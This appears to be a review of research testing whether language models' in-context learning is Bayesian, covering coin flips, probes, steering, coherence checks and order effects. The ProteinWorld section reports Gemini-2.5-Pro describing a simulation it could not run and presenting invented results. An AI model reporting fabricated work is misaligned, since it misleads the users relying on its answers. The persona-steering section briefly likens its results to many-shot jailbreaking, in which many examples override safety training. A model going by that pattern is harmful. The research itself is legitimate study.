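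The weight σ(η) depends on the network's training but not on the prompt. If a network gives equal weight to the two readers from the start of this section, then on the text with 600 H's in 1,000 words, the formula averages their predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 to get 0.5. But a Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would treat the text as evidence about that too. The text is far more probable under the full range of sources than under A and B alone, so the Bayesian's prediction should be very close to 0.6. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only on prompts from training tasks, where this problem is least likely to show.

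### Whether generalisation lasts

The formula implies that a network with enough training will nearly always end up memorising. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, longer training only brought networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, because the earlier study measured only the distance to ridge regression. In their regression runs with many tasks, networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising predictor faster. The two observations can therefore both be correct, and it is still unknown what would happen with much longer training.

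In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The results suggest two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorises the chains without ever learning the best general method. Between the two, it learns that method and later loses it. The period of generalisation grows roughly as one over the squared distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance makes it about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above the upper threshold, the network cannot reliably store the individual chains and so generalises indefinitely. A finite training run cannot confirm that generalisation lasts indefinitely, but a storage limit would explain why Raventós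 and colleagues saw no return to memorising.

The underlying cause may be the amount of data per task rather than the number of tasks. Data per task usually shrinks as tasks are added, but *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two. When each task kept enough data, networks went on retrieving memorised tasks even when there were many. Wider networks also kept using memorised tasks at higher task counts. A large language model has more capacity and more data than these networks, so their thresholds can't be applied to it.

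### Choosing a class of rules from the prompt

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a network can choose between a narrow and a broad prior using the prompt alone. Each training sequence came from one of two classes of rules, with equal probability. The narrow class contained the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to each of the numbers 0 to 15 and wrap around after 15. The broad class contained every one-to-one pairing of inputs with outputs, about 2 × 10¹³ rules.

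Suppose the prompt shows that 3 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 9. The first pair has probability 1/16 under either class. Given that pair, the second is certain under a rotation but has probability 1/15 under the broad class. The posterior probability of a rotation is therefore 15/16, or 0.938, and a third consistent pair raises it to 0.995. The narrow class gains because it spreads its probability over fewer outcomes, which is how Bayes' rule favours simple explanations without an added penalty for complexity.

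If the next input is 10, a rotation gives 14. The exact probability of 14 is 0.938 + 0.062/14 = 0.942, where the second term is the chance that the rule comes from the broad class and also gives 14. Dalal and colleagues could recover the network's implicit posterior for the class by working backwards from the probability it assigns to 14.

They also used involutions, rules that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 becomes 7 then 7 becomes 3. A network with 2.8 million parameters had these average errors in the entropy of its predictions:

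| Narrow class | Symbols | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Ordinary numbers | 0.12 |
| Rotations | Arbitrary labels with fixed meanings | 0.009 |
| Rotations | Labels reassigned in every sequence | 1.28 |
| Involutions | Ordinary numbers | 0.011 |
| Involutions | Labels reassigned in every sequence | 0.009 |

The network also distinguished involutions from rules that move symbols in cycles of three. Neither class contains the other, so the network could not have told them apart just by preferring the narrower class until the evidence contradicted that choice.

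When the labels changed in every sequence, the network could not recognise a rotation, although a header gave the labels' order and an ideal observer could have used it. A version with 316 million parameters did little better, with an error of 1.17 bits. Networks also failed on rules of the form *ax* + *b*, even with ordinary numbers, though the researchers didn't try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning for rotations. Five general-purpose assistants from 2024 and 2025 shifted towards involutions as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors, measured by cruder methods, were all at least 0.55 bits.

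### Whether any behaviour counts as Bayesian

Whether a model is Bayesian depends on which prior it is judged against, and Wurgaft and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. The network that failed on relabelled rotations had still learned that no output occurs twice, and it behaved much like an ideal observer whose prior leaves rotations out. Someone who chose the prior after seeing the results could therefore call this failure Bayesian. Likewise, the networks of Raventós and colleagues above the threshold are non-Bayesian if the prior is the set of training tasks, but nearly ideal if it is the full Gaussian.

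If we can choose any prior, a single prediction shows very little about whether a model updates its beliefs correctly. If a model gives H a probability of 0.7 after H, H, T, a prior of 0.69 for source A makes that prediction correct. But the same prior must also fit the model's predictions on every other text, and such a prior may not exist. For example, the reader who counts each word twice gives "H, T" a probability of 0.168 and "T, H" 0.176. No prior over sources that draw their words independently can produce this difference, because every such source makes the two orders equally likely.

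The claim that a model is Bayesian is weak if any prior will do. By de Finetti's theorem, if a model assigns coherent probabilities to sequences of any length, and those probabilities don't depend on the order of the observations, its predictions match Bayesian inference under some prior. Calling such a model Bayesian then adds nothing to saying that order doesn't matter.

The account by Wurgaft and colleagues is more constrained because it uses only three fitted numbers across hundreds of conditions. An earlier method that fitted the weights separately for each condition would have needed more than 900 in many of the same configurations. However, the account describes a learner that departs from Bayes' rule, because one of the three numbers, α, discounts training evidence that an exact Bayesian would count in full.

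A researcher can also fully specify a prior before looking at the results. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) does this, then calculates the prior's exact predictions and compares them with a transformer's loss and its response to controlled interventions.

Researchers can also estimate the prior from the model's own output. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) did this in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* with a transformer trained on coin tosses. They estimated its posterior from long continuations of a prompt, as in the earlier example of H, H, T, and its prior from sequences generated from an empty prompt. Each training coin's probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the recovered prior was close to uniform. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior was also close to the exact one.

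The method can distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same next prediction, such as the mixture of A and B and the single source C. Aswadi and colleagues used it and again found both the task threshold and the temporary generalisation, which suggests that neither was an artefact of comparing predictions.

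## Pretrained models given evidence with a known right answer

Researchers can't calculate an ideal observer's beliefs about ordinary text, but they can prompt a pretrained model with data from a known process and compare its predictions with the exact answer. These models learned from ordinary text rather than from that process, so their priors are also unknown at the start.

### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used a coin of unknown bias. They prompted models with 50 wordings of "I flipped a coin and it landed on", read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" from the next-token distribution, and rescaled them to sum to 1. Most of the models were open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in both base and post-trained versions.

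Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When given a statement such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", the base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Post-trained models did slightly better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The bias towards heads is wrong for coins but might match how often each outcome appears in text, if people write about coins landing on heads more often than tails.

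Example flips worked much better than statements. Three flips in the prompt brought the predictions considerably closer to the coin's true bias, although a gap remained even after 100 flips.

To work out how far the predictions should move, one needs a prior over the coin's possible biases. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which acts like a memory of imaginary flips. If the prior is worth h₀ heads and t₀ tails, then after k heads in n real flips the posterior is Beta(h₀ + k, t₀ + n − k), and the probability that the next flip is heads is

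p(heads) = (h₀ + k) / (h₀ + t₀ + n)

A uniform prior has h₀ = t₀ = 1. Compare it with a prior worth seven heads and three tails, for a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time:

| Flips seen | Heads among them | Prediction from the uniform prior | Prediction from the heads-biased prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.206 | 0.245 |

Both columns follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the bad prior has less effect as evidence accumulates. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models' errors come mostly from a poor prior, and that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way.

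Another of their experiments suggests that conclusion is too generous. They showed the models 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, then 50 flips of one with a 25% chance. The ordinary Beta update didn't fit the models' predictions. An update that multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a discount factor d before adding each new flip, so that old flips gradually lose influence, fit much better. The fitted values of d, where 1 means no discounting, ranged from 0.31 for the post-trained Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the post-trained Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value was 0.88 for the base model and 0.47 for the post-trained model.

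In the long run, the remembered flips add up to the weight of 1/(1 − d) fresh ones, which is about eight for the base Llama model and two for the post-trained one. These are the average predictions that the formula gives for each:

| Flips since the change | No discount | d = 0.88 (base Llama) | d = 0.47 (post-trained Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
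| 10 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forgetting helps here because the coin did change, and an ideal observer who expected changes would also discount old flips. With a steady coin, forgetting makes predictions worse. If d is 0.47, the latest flip carries 53% of the weight, so the prediction jumps with every flip and never settles. For a coin that always has a 75% chance of heads, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.26, however long the sequence. A model that predicts this way has a strange belief about how often coins change, as well as a poor prior about their bias. Its predictions also depend on the order of the flips, which shouldn't matter for a steady coin. These values come from a sequence with a switch, so the models may forget less when nothing changes.

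*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) generalises the discount by raising the whole posterior to the power d before each update. The same test can then use a die whose favoured face changes, or a normal distribution whose mean drops from 2 to −2.

### Larger models and overreaction

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) repeated the coin test as a conversation, with one flip per turn for 100 turns. They tested seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and compared its probability of heads with the probability given by the Beta formula under a uniform prior.

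The predictions for coins with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of heads moved apart in the right order, more clearly in larger models. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models' predictions could also change visibly when all the flips appeared in a single prompt instead of over many turns.

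Post-training may explain some of the overreaction, since rewarding a model for correct guesses pushes the probability it gives the likelier answer towards 1, even if its activations encode a bias of 0.75.

Samanta and colleagues also tested inferences about people. They derived four types of viewer from a public collection of film ratings. They showed the models up to 50 ratings by one viewer, with the films' names removed, and asked them to infer the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film.

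Larger models inferred the viewer's type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predicted ratings. The predictions could improve when the model was told to assume the viewer belonged to the type it considered most likely, which suggests that the models had trouble using the type they had inferred. The comparison with an ideal observer wasn't quite fair, because the observer used each type's full distribution of ratings for every film, while the models were given only the averages.

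### Numbers from a normal distribution

Sarfati and colleagues chose a task where the model's output shows a whole distribution rather than a single number, as in coin-flip prediction. Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token distribution after a list such as "533,460,689," is a distribution over possible next numbers.

When the numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the model's output was nearly uniform at first and closely matched the true distribution after about 100 numbers. A histogram of 100 such numbers is still ragged, but the output was already a smooth bell curve. The researchers infer that the model's prior favours normal distributions.

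The match reveals little about how certain the model is of the mean. After 100 numbers, an ideal observer's uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of about 100/√100 = 10. This raises the standard deviation of its prediction for the next number only from 100 to √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5, so an observer who was certain of the mean would make almost the same prediction. Sarfati and colleagues call the internal state a posterior, but at this stage the output shows little more than estimates of the mean and the spread.

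They then looked at how the activations changed as they varied the source's mean from 300 to 700, and separately its standard deviation from 20 to 200. Each series of activations formed a smooth curve rather than a straight line. A single direction can't follow such a curve, so they used *linear field probes*, a method Yocum and colleagues proposed in 2025 that uses a family of linear probes, each responding to a different value of the same quantity. They trained nine probes together as a classifier, for means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700.

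The classifier identified the right mean 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last. Two further results suggest that the nine probes belong to one continuous family:

- Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400.
- A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 got worse at distinguishing pairs of means further along the curve, as one would expect if the curve bends.

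The curvature matters for steering. Suppose we want to move a prediction's centre from 300 to 500 without changing its spread. The standard method subtracts the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for a mean of 700, then adds half the difference to the activation. This moves the activation along a straight line between two points on a curve. The halfway point lies off the curve, where activations don't correspond to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The steered predictions did reach a mean of 500, but they were far too spread out.

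When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. A version based on the probes also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Steering a curved representation can therefore change the model's uncertainty when the experimenter meant to change only its estimate.

### When the source changes

The same researchers also switched the source partway through. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700, with the same spread throughout. The mean of the model's predictions soon settled near 700. Their spread first widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to its true value.

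In an appendix, they compare this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one fixed normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. After n numbers from the new source, this observer predicts a mean of about

(1000 × 300 + n × 700) / (1000 + n)

At n = 100, the observer's predicted mean is only 336, with a standard deviation of 152. At n = 1,000, the predicted mean is 500, with a standard deviation of 224, so the observer's best guess falls in a range where the source produces few numbers. Llama adapted much faster than this observer.

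The model therefore doesn't behave like an ideal observer who assumes a fixed source, but that assumption is wrong here because the source changes. The number 700 is about 3,000 times as probable under the new source as under the old one. An observer who allowed for a change in both mean and spread would notice the switch within a number or two, but would need about 200 numbers from the new source to estimate its spread to within about 5%. Compared with that observer, Llama's mean adapted about as it should, and some of the delay in its spread is reasonable.

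The model also seems to learn that the source changes. When a longer sequence alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster to later switches than to early ones.

Hidden Markov models are a harder test because their hidden state can change at every step. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, found that pretrained models predict such sequences almost as accurately as possible. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* investigates how they do this, using 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and 75 hidden Markov settings with four states each. In most settings, the models' predictions approached those of an ideal observer as the sequence grew towards 4,096 symbols, even though the observer knew the probabilities governing each process and the models had to infer them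 from the sequence.

No single known algorithm matched the models in every setting. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch, a standard method that explicitly estimates the process's probabilities, because it did well on short sequences, where language models improve only gradually. Some of the closest matches were simple methods that predict the next symbol from the last few. These methods keep no running belief about the hidden state, but they can still predict well when the state changes often, because older symbols soon become uninformative. Near-perfect prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks a posterior over hidden states.

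The study also found that changing the models' activations along small sets of directions affected their predictions. Earlier layers contained similar information that later computation bypassed.

### Evidence and steering on the log-odds scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that evidence in a prompt and steering both change what a model does by changing its belief in a concept. In their main experiments, the concept was a persona, such as a psychopath. Each example in the prompt paired the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" with the answer that fitted the persona. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to a new question.

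By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the persona are its prior log-odds plus the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that steering adds a constant to the prior log-odds, in proportion to the size of the steering vector:

log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the size of the steering vector. The other three parameters are fitted: a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The evidence term has the same form as in Wurgaft and colleagues' account of pretraining, with examples in place of training steps.

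For illustration, let b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2. The formula then gives these probabilities for an answer that fits the persona:

| Examples | Steering of −1 | No steering | Steering of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The persona seems absent at first, then takes over within a few dozen examples. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of examples overcomes a model's training against harmful behaviour. The formula also predicts when the change will come. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 0.5:

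N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B with five personas and up to 128 examples. They fitted the four parameters to data from some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size, although the crossover points for one correlated at 0.91. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed fewer examples but followed the same pattern.

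The formula did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the probability of a fitting answer towards 0.5 even after many examples. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

These correlations support the claim that evidence and steering add on the log-odds scale, but they are weaker evidence that the model's beliefs are correct. Nobody knows the exact posterior for a persona, and a high correlation shows only that the fitted curve has the right shape. If the examples were independent and equally informative, each would add the same amount to the log-odds. In the illustration, the first 16 examples add 4 and the next 48 add only 4 more, which is another departure from exact updating that the parameter α absorbs. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and the model's response to a single prompt may be less regular.

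The results also do not show that steering changes a prior in particular, since adding a fixed amount of evidence would have the same effect on the log-odds. Another explanation does not involve belief at all. The log-odds between "Yes" and "No" are the difference between two numbers that the last layer computes, so a steering vector that shifted this difference by the same amount for every prompt would produce the same pattern.

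### Posteriors that a model works out in writing

The tests above mostly measure an *implicit* belief, one that affects the next-token distribution in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). A model can also calculate a posterior in writing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared the probabilities that models give immediately with those they give after reasoning or running code.

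They first checked whether the models' stated probabilities obey the rules of probability, using *Dutch books*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, even though each bet looks fair to the person who takes it. In one chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In another, it gave a 55% chance that a Democrat would not win. A person who bought both bets at these prices would pay 1.05 and get back 1, whoever won.

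The tests covered three rules, with ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the three models they tested broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked related questions in the same chat, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one.

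Even a difference between 30% and 35% counts as a violation, so random variation between answers could cause some of the violations. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asked whether courts would "block" a rule or "strike down" the rule, which aren't quite the same. The better results within one chat also don't require a stable belief, since a model that has its earlier answer of 50% in the chat only has to subtract it from 100%.

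The main tests measure how well models update. In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify a protein from experiments in a fictional world, so it can't have memorised the answer. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each protein's properties, and the results so far. In the simple version, each experiment reveals the exact value of one property, which is normally distributed for each protein.

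In one example there were four proteins with equal priors, and an experiment gave a result of −1.466. For a protein called Xylocorein, this property has a mean of −0.784 and a variance of 0.430, which makes the probability density of the result 0.354. For Nebulase, with a mean of 0.943 and a variance of 0.808, the density is 0.012. The other two proteins are practically impossible. Dividing each density by their total gives the posterior:

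| Protein | Exact posterior | Gemma-4-31B without reasoning | Gemma-4-31B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| The other two | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model gave the right option the highest probability, but its log-odds for Xylocorein against Nebulase were 0.59 instead of the correct 3.38 (in natural logarithms). With reasoning, it wrote out the densities and normalised them correctly, then kept checking the result at great length.

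The full test used five worlds with eight proteins each. Filbry and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the model's. For comparison, they also let an ideal observer choose its own experiments. Without reasoning, all five models diverged considerably from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, the probability these models gave the right protein was at least 0.30 lower than the ideal observer's. With reasoning, the three models that supported it had a KL divergence close to zero, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal observer.

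The second test was 20 Questions, in which the model tries to guess an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, taking one answer at a time, and combined these probabilities with Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the model's judgment of how well the animal fitted all the answers together. Because there was no external posterior to compare with, this measures whether the model's judgments are consistent, not whether they are true. Consistency was poor without reasoning and much better with it. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

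### Where written calculation needs code

The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, because the proteins' properties depend on one another in complicated ways. The usual solution is to simulate many random proteins of each kind and count how often they produce the observed results. The following table shows Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers in one example after two experiments:

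| Protein | Posterior from simulation | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

Gemini's KL divergence from the simulated posterior is about 1.55 bits with reasoning alone and nearly zero with code. Without code, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation, described running one, which it couldn't do, and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used a rough argument about averages and gave Luminase and Somatoplexin probabilities of exactly zero. No later evidence could correct that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a zero stays zero. With code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and used the results.

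A correct written posterior is evidence that a model can do the calculation, but not that its forward pass already contained the answer. Gemma's 0.643 and 0.967 came from the same weights and the same evidence. The 0.643 is also an imperfect measure of implicit belief, because the model had to turn means and variances into a number with no room to write out the arithmetic. Models in the coin-flip experiments also made poor use of a stated bias but learned much more from examples. Ordinary pretraining may make models better at implicit inference from samples than from descriptions of a distribution.

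The written method also needs a prior and likelihoods, which ProteinWorld supplies. A request for vegetarian recipes comes with neither, so a model reasoning about the writer's sex has to estimate how often men and women would write such a message. If those estimates are wrong, the posterior will be badly calibrated even when the arithmetic is correct.

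## Tests of coherence that need no right answer

When a model's coin predictions differ from an ideal observer's, the model may be updating badly, or it may have started from a different prior. But some rules hold for every prior, so a different prior can't explain why a model breaks them. Researchers can check whether a model follows these rules without knowing the right answer.

### Two rules for exchangeable data

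One rule is that when a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the order of past flips should not affect the prediction of the next one. Each possible bias makes all orders of the same flips equally likely, so under any prior the prediction can depend only on the numbers of heads and tails.

The other rule is the martingale property: today's prediction must equal the average of tomorrow's predictions, weighted by today's probabilities. With a uniform prior, the prediction after three heads and one tail is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 4/6. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and another tail would lower it to 4/7. The weighted average is

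4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 28/42 = 4/6

With a prior worth seven heads and three tails, the predicted probability of heads after observing three heads and one tail is 10/14. Another flip changes it to 11/15 if it lands heads or 10/15 if it lands tails, and the average of these, weighted by the current predicted probability of each outcome, is still 10/14. An observer who expects the prediction to rise on average should already have raised it.

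A model that writes one token at a time automatically satisfies part of the martingale property. The probability it gives to heads on the flip after next is, by definition, the weighted average of the predictions it would make after the next flip. The property also requires this average to equal the probability it gives to heads on the next flip. A model that fails this requirement hasn't contradicted itself, because its predictions could be right for a coin whose bias changes. The failure shows that the model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but it doesn't rule out every Bayesian account of the model.

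A predictor can satisfy the martingale property even if its predictions depend on the order of the flips. One example is a predictor that halves its old counts before adding each flip, much like the forgetful models in the coin-flip experiments. If its counts are four heads and two tails, it predicts heads with probability 4/6. A head moves this to 3/4 and a tail moves it to 2/4. Weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each flip is, these average 4/6, as the martingale property requires. But a head followed by a tail leaves the prediction at 1/2, while a tail followed by a head leaves it at 2/3.

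The reader who counts every word twice has the opposite problem. With sources A and B, its prediction depends only on the counts. But it starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.72 after an H or 0.44 after a T, which average 0.608 when weighted by the reader's own probabilities for H and T. Mittal and colleagues point out more generally that a transformer designed to ignore the order of its context need not make exchangeable predictions. In their experiments, such a design also performed worse than an ordinary transformer.

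### Letting a model continue its own data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property by having models extend a set of data. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company has a model generate results for the other 50 many times, and uses the completed trials to decide whether to stop early. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction for the next real patient.

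The researchers used three kinds of data:

- flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records in which 70% of people with a fever have a disease, compared with 30% of people without one

The prompts stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. The models, all released between 2020 and 2023, were two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In the coin and number tests, each model received 20 to 100 observations and generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data.

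Falck and colleagues calculated three statistics. The first, T₁, is the average value in the first half of a continuation minus the average in the second half. The martingale property implies that its expected value is zero. If the share of heads rises from 0.50 in the first half to 0.56 in the second, T₁ is −0.06. The second, T₂, measures whether a value is more closely related to the next one than to later ones, as it would be if a model wrote long streaks. They compared T₁ and T₂ with the range that an ideal observer's continuations would produce. With 50 observations, changing the observer's prior hardly altered this range.

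Most models stayed within the range on short continuations of the coin data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when the continuations were twice as long as the data. When Llama-2 and Mistral wrote 1,000 flips after seeing 100, both drifted steadily towards one side of the coin. With normal data centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, though many appeared to pass when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

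GPT-3.5 also broke a simpler rule. An observer who knows that the source has a variance of 1 but is unsure of its mean must predict numbers with a variance of at least 1. In one setting, GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71.

The third statistic, T₃, measures uncertainty about the coin's bias. Each continuation has its own share of heads, and T₃ is the width of the range that contains the middle half of these shares. For a fair coin, the standard deviation of an ideal observer's posterior is about 0.5/√n, or 0.10 after 25 flips and 0.05 after 100, so T₃ should also halve. T₃ shrank too slowly for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also too certain after a few flips. A strong prior near 0.5 could explain that early certainty, but not the excess uncertainty later. The large GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian pattern but did not match it.

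T₁ and T₂ would miss a model that uses only the latest coin flips, because such a model satisfies the martingale property. T₃ would detect it, because the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias never goes away, so its T₃ stops shrinking.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. The long continuations are weaker evidence about the model's belief when it first reads the data, because the model conditions on its own earlier mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers anticipated this and based most of their tests on short continuations, with outliers removed.

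Post-training may be part of the cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models tested that had been trained to follow instructions, and they generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

The result matters for methods that treat a model's continuations as samples from its posterior. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) uses continuations to judge whether a model suits a task. The method checks how often data generated by the model would be at least as improbable under the model as real examples it hasn't seen. Its derivation assumes the model's predictions are at least approximately exchangeable.

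### What order effects cost

Falck and colleagues shuffled the observations between continuations, so their martingale tests provide little evidence about the effect of prompt order. In earlier work they cite, reordering the examples in a prompt could reduce a model's text classification performance from state of the art to random guessing.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much they cost in log loss. Let b be the ideal observer's prediction, which is the same for every order, and let q be the model's prediction for one particular order. Let q̄ be the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

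average of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left side is the extra loss from using a single order chosen at random. KL(b ‖ q̄) is the part that remains after averaging, and J is the part due to order. J can't be negative, because the logarithm penalises a prediction that is too low more than it rewards one that is equally far above the average. For illustration, suppose the right probability of heads is 0.6 and there are two possible orders:

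| Model's predictions in the two orders | Average prediction | Extra loss from a random order (bits) | Extra loss of the average (bits) | J (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0308 | 0 | 0.0308 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0755 | 0.0326 | 0.0429 |

Averaging removes the error in the top row because the two mistakes cancel. In the bottom row, one order gives the right answer and the other is too high, so the average is still too high.

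Chlon and colleagues measured this extra loss in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 coin flips in a single order, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one. When they averaged the predictions over orders, a closely related measure was about 0.002 and 0.001, which supports their claim that the models are nearly Bayesian on average.

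The penalties look small partly because log loss penalizes small errors in probability only slightly. The smaller model's penalty was 0.020 bits, while its average error in the probability of heads was about 0.04. For comparison, after 256 flips of a fair coin, an ideal observer's remaining uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of only 0.03.

Long sequences also can't distinguish Bayesian prediction from simply using the share of heads so far, because the two give almost the same answer. Short sequences provide better evidence. After four flips, the averaged predictions were 0.13 to 0.15 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw share. Adding one to each count before taking the share fitted almost as well as the researchers' chosen prior, but that rule is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

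Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, which marks each token's position in a transformer's input. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they restarted the position numbers at the beginning of every example. On a task where order was irrelevant, this cut the variance between orders by a factor of 21 and raised the loss only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. On a task where the first example mattered most, it raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

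They also trained small networks without positional encoding, and the predictions didn't vary with order at all. But they had designed these networks to ignore order when no encoding was present, so this result can't show that encoding is the only cause. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) identifies another obstacle, the causal mask, which stops each position from reading later ones. A simplified transformer with the mask provably can't learn to undo a shuffle, and removing the mask raised accuracy from random guessing to nearly perfect. The mask may therefore explain some of the variation that remained in the pretrained model.

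The order of material in the prompt affects the loss more for some tasks and models than for others. On 1,200 exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats and barely changed accuracy. When the prompt contained between 3 and 60 passages of evidence, averaging over their order lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for a Qwen model but by 0.010 for a Llama model.

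Chlon and colleagues answer much of the objection about order but not the one about drift. The reader who counts every word twice has a J of zero but breaks the martingale property. Chlon and colleagues scored single predictions on data they supplied, and a model can do well on those even if it drifts when it extends the data itself. Their answer on order is incomplete because a user normally gets the prediction for one order, not the average over orders. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses both problems in practice by shuffling the prompt and discarding continuations that look non-Bayesian.

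### Answering one question many times

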